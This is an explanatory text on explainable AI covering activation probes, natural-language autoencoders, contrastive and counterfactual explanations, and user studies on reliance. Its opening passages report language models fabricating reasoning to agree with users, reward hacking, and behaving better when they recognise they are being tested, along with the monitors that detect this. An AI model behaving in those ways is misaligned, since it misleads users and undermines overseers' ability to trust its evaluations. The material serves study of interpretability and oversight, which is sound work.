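If a model's written explanation leaves things out, developers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Anthropic researchers traced these steps inside Claude and found that it sometimes made up reasoning to agree with a user, which reading the answer alone would not have revealed.

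One way to use activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects one particular pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it while the model is in use. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe also detects only the pattern it was trained to find, so it would not help someone who had not thought of night-time applications.

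*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One copy of the language model under study turns a list of activations into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model had sometimes internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its text.

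The descriptions are also explanations, so they too may be unfaithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could end up using wording that lets one copy rebuild the numbers but means something else to a human reader. Fidelity scores have the same weakness. The researchers therefore confirmed their main cases with independent methods. They also found that AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, even without seeing its training data.

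Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than describing them, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of a set of alignment tests, but when Anthropic's researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. So the model's perfect score was partly due to its recognising the tests. The 8% is a rough figure because subtracting a pattern may also disturb other things, and the DeepMind team says the method only partly corrected the problem.

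None of this gives a complete account that someone could compare with a model's own text line by line. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full explanation of how a neural network works, but Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult. The team now puts more effort into tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in some of its working monitors, but the team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

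These checks also require access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so outsiders can examine those models. A lender that rents a closed model sees only the text it produces, and depends on the developer to find out whether the reasons given in that text are the real ones.

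## Contrast, selection and interaction in explanations

A faithful account of how a lending model reached its decision may not tell a refused applicant what they want to know. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. According to his survey, people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, and when they explain something, they fit the explanation to what the listener already believes.

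### Why this and not that

A contrastive question has the form "Why P and not Q?", where Q, which researchers call the foil, is the alternative the person had expected. The applicant in the toy example earns 40,000, has missed two payments and scored 3, but approval requires more than 5. Suppose the applicant's sister also earns 40,000 but has never missed a payment, so she scored 8 − 0 + 1 = 9 and got a loan. A colleague who has missed two payments but earns 60,000 scored 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 and also got one. If the applicant asks "Why was I refused and not my sister?", the answer is the missed payments, but if they ask the same question about the colleague, the answer is the applicant's lower income.

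*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ. If the lender's model used a hundred features, the lender could leave out everything the applicant and the sister have in common.

Feature contributions also depend on a comparison, but the applicant doesn't choose it. The SHAP contributions of −2 for income and −3 for missed payments compared this applicant with the average one, so they can't be used to answer either question. A lender that sends everyone the same kind of letter has to guess each applicant's foil.

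### Choosing a few causes

The refusal had many causes, including the cut-off of 5 and the lender's decision to count missed payments at all, but people rarely want the full list. Miller's survey covers several influences on which cause they pick, such as how abnormal it is and whether somebody could have controlled it. Both would make people more likely to pick the missed payments here, since the average applicant has missed only one.

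Selection makes an explanation easier to understand, but it also lets the explainer leave out an embarrassing cause. For example, the lender that penalised Emil for applying at 3 a.m. could mention only his missed payment.

As Miller's point about statistics suggests, an applicant would probably find "most people with your record default" a poor explanation unless the lender also said why missed payments lead to defaults. But a loan officer deciding whether to follow the model may need such figures, including how often it is wrong about similar applicants.

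### What the listener already knows

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) show how a short explanation can convey more than it states. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. In their model, a tan requires either a trip to Rome in sunny weather or some other cause, such as a tanning salon. Bob knows this, and before Alice answers he considers five combinations of Rome, sun and salon that would produce a tan. Her answer leaves only the two in which Rome was a cause. It was sunny in both, so Bob learns about the weather although Alice never mentioned it.

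If Bob already knew that Alice had been in Rome, or that it had rained there all week, the same answer would be a poor explanation. Similarly, an officer with the applicant's file open learns nothing new from "two missed payments", but might not know that each missed payment cancels out 15,000 of income in the model. If told this, they could judge whether that is too harsh for someone who missed payments while in hospital.

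The timing of explanations also matters. Mueller and colleagues describe research by Alam in which explanations affected people's trust in and satisfaction with a simulated diagnosis system only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. They suggest letting users ask for explanations when they need them, since the right moment may be hard for an algorithm to predict.

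### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation is contrastive because it states what would have turned a refusal into an approval. Most methods produce a single set of values, but an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, chosen so that any combination within the ranges has the desired result. In the toy example, the applicant might be told that the lender would have approved the loan with an income between 40,000 and 50,000 and at most one missed payment. The weakest combination, an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, which is still enough for approval.

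Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds of counterfactual with SHAP scores and with no explanation. They assigned 236 people at random to the four groups. A model estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The counterfactuals stated what would have lowered its estimate by €50,000. The experiment had three parts:

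1. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and any explanation, estimated the true price and then learned it.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. They then learned both and saw any explanation.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. Large errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card. For half of these houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

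In the first part, the interval group's estimates were about 0.16 closer to the true prices, on a standardised scale, than those of the group without explanations. The other two explanations made no significant difference. In the second part, no explanation significantly improved people's guesses about the price or the model's estimate. In the third part, only the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, and only when all the features were visible. When some were hidden, all four groups chose the model most of the time.

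Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are better, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that intervals are better than no explanation than that they are better than single values.

It also leaves open whether the extra reliance was appropriate. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they chose the model, so choosing it more often was probably sensible. But Raees and Papangelis count reliance on an accurate system as appropriate only if people can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Participants could not do this, because they chose before seeing the model's estimate. The model was also equally accurate for every group, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have had to vary its accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted.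 The interval group was no better at predicting the model, so there is little sign that better understanding led it to rely on the model more.

### Correcting the model's reasons

Participants in that experiment could accept or reject the model but not change it. In explanatory debugging, people use the explanation to correct the model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the idea with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It works in a loop:

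1. The program predicts a folder for each message and displays its reasons. These are the words that influenced it, with stronger evidence in larger letters, and the number of messages already in each folder.
2. The person looks through the list of all the words the program uses. They can add or delete words, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. They can also put messages in the right folder as further training examples.
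3. The program recalculates its predictions immediately. Arrows show where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that changed folder. An undo button reverses changes to the words.

Dragging a bar changes a term in the model's formula. The model estimates how likely a word is in hockey messages from how often it occurs in the hockey folder, and normally adds one imaginary occurrence of every word so that no probability is zero. Suppose the list has ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "Stanley" accounts for four of those occurrences. The estimate for "Stanley" is (4 + 1) ÷ (40 + 10) = 10%. If dragging its bar upwards adds ten more imaginary occurrences, the estimate becomes (4 + 11) ÷ (40 + 20) = 25%. Someone using a program like this could have repaired the newsgroup classifier by deleting "Posting".

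Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be true and complete without overwhelming people, so they chose a simple model that starts with ten words. Completeness conflicts with Miller's finding that people expect only a few causes, but complete and selective explanations suit different purposes. An applicant may need only the cause that made their result differ from their sister's. Someone correcting a model needs to see all the words it uses, because they can't delete a word they haven't seen.

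In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible, starting with only ten sorted messages. Forty used the full version, and 37 used a version without explanations, where they could only sort messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of a folder's messages and puts few wrong ones in it.

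| | Sorting messages only | Explanations and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages sorted by hand | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with the program's short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with every word in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People with explanations built better models than people who only sorted messages, using about a quarter as many sorted messages, and did not find the work more demanding. The last row comes from a later calculation in which Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on all the words. The models from people who had only sorted messages then did better because they had many more examples. Explanatory debugging is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

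The difference in understanding is probably smaller than it looks. During the test, only the explanation group could look at a word list like the one in the program. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, where such a list would help most. The full version also added explanations and corrections together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

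Explanatory debugging brings explanation into the training loop of interactive machine learning. The cellist had to find her model's faults by playing to it, whereas EluciDebug's users could read some of them from a list. The method also lets researchers judge explanations by whether they lead to a more accurate model. It suits email because people know where their own messages belong. A loan officer doesn't have the same authority about who will repay, so an officer who made missed payments count for less might make the model worse, and it could take years for anyone to find out.

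### Making people think before they accept advice

Even a well-chosen explanation doesn't help someone who ignores it. In medicine, cognitive forcing functions, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

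Some participants worked alone. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, in some cases along with the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The results for choosing the ingredient to replace were:

| | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
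| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

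Overall accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the rise from 8% to 27% on those meals should have added nearly 5 points. This implies that people's accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently made them reject some correct advice as well.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the systems they trusted and preferred. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through. However, average preference ratings did not differ significantly between forcing (3.62) and immediate advice (3.78).

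### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that cognitive forcing does not solve the main problem. He imagines two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and in Miller's view cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking. Contrastive explanations have the same fault if they include reasons why the recommended option is better than another but no reasons why the other might be right.

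Miller proposes systems that behave like Prudence, which he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely without choosing one. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's position on the back, its scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry and itchiness as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the other conditions in the same way. Miller supports this approach with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

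One way to calculate such evidence is to divide how often a fact occurs when an option is true by how often it occurs when the option is false. Suppose 10% of people who repay their loans have missed two payments before, compared with 40% of those who default. Two missed payments then divide the odds of repayment by four. If 30% of those who repay and 20% of those who default have an income of 40,000, that income multiplies the odds by 1.5. If 80% of all applicants repay, the odds start at 4 to 1 and become 4 × ¼ × 1.5 = 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of repayment. This assumes that income and missed payments are unrelated within each group. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of each factor, so the weights can be added instead of multiplied.

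In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested evidence of this kind with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The third group saw evidence about all three price levels but no prediction.

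| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on every option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence on every option greatly reduced their agreement with wrong predictions and took no more time, though it also led to some under-reliance. Merely hiding the prediction worked less well, because people couldn't tell which price level the evidence referred to and often ignored it.

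The advantage depends on the model's high error rate. Compared with the usual recommendation, evidence on every option prevented about 21 in 100 agreements with wrong predictions and lost about 7 in 100 agreements with right ones. If those rates stayed the same for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would avoid about 2 errors in every 100 cases but reject about 6 more right answers. The gains and losses would be equal for a model that was right about 76% of the time. Even that figure is too high, because someone who rejects one wrong price level can still choose the other wrong one.

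Hiding the model's prediction also does not fully conceal it, because people can see which option has the most evidence in its favour. In a second study of people's written reasons, all the participants who saw evidence on every option chose "medium" for one house because the evidence favoured it, but the right answer was "high". A lender would also gain less from seeing evidence on every option than a doctor with seven possible diagnoses, because a loan has only two outcomes. Evidence for repayment is evidence against default, so a second list would repeat the first with the signs reversed.

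### Time, effort and unequal benefit

These designs require people to do more of the thinking, and the maze experiments suggested that they may decline if it does not seem worth the effort. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

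If a lender imposed a 30-second delay on each application, an officer with 60 applications a day would spend half an hour waiting. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. A system would then have to predict which cases those are, partly from the model's uncertainty, and would miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

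There may also be drawbacks for experts. Miller warns against treating intuition as a fault to suppress, and cites a gastroenterology study in which intuition led to more accurate diagnoses than step-by-step reasoning. Le and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use that advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

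The benefits may also be unequal. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing lowered over-reliance in choosing the ingredient from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, so the evidence for unequal benefit is suggestive at most. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a reason to try stricter designs with low scorers, who may not mind them.

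### Conversation with a language model

Conversation could solve the problem of the unknown foil, because an applicant can ask "Why did my sister get a loan?" and follow up if they learn nothing new from the answer. A language model can hold such a conversation. It could also play Prudence by asking the officer for a provisional decision and then making the case against it. Mueller and colleagues describe older systems that criticised a user's plan in a similar way, and cite research in which people learned better when they explained something to themselves.

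However, the language model must get its answers from the lending model. If the applicant asks what would happen if their income were 5,000 higher, a program can run the formula and get a score of 9 − 6 + 1 = 4, which is still a refusal. A language model that answers without running the formula may produce a fluent guess. Even when it runs the formula, its answer includes only some of the facts, and that selection can mislead too.

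Conversation lets people ask better questions, but it also gives a persuasive model more chances to give them bad answers. The few law students who could explore several explanations of the biased bail model mostly rejected it. However, people who discussed hard questions with a language model could not tell good advice from bad unless they learned the right answers.

Access to evidence may matter more than the form of the explanation. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, participants reported using the documents in their decisions whether or not they got a written explanation. Sun adds that when people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. Participants chose whether to use the evidence, so those who did may already have been more sceptical. The explanations were also fixed texts, so the experiment does not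 test whether asking questions helps. Still, the results suggest that a lender's chatbot should put the applicant's file and the model's actual output next to its answers so that people can compare them.
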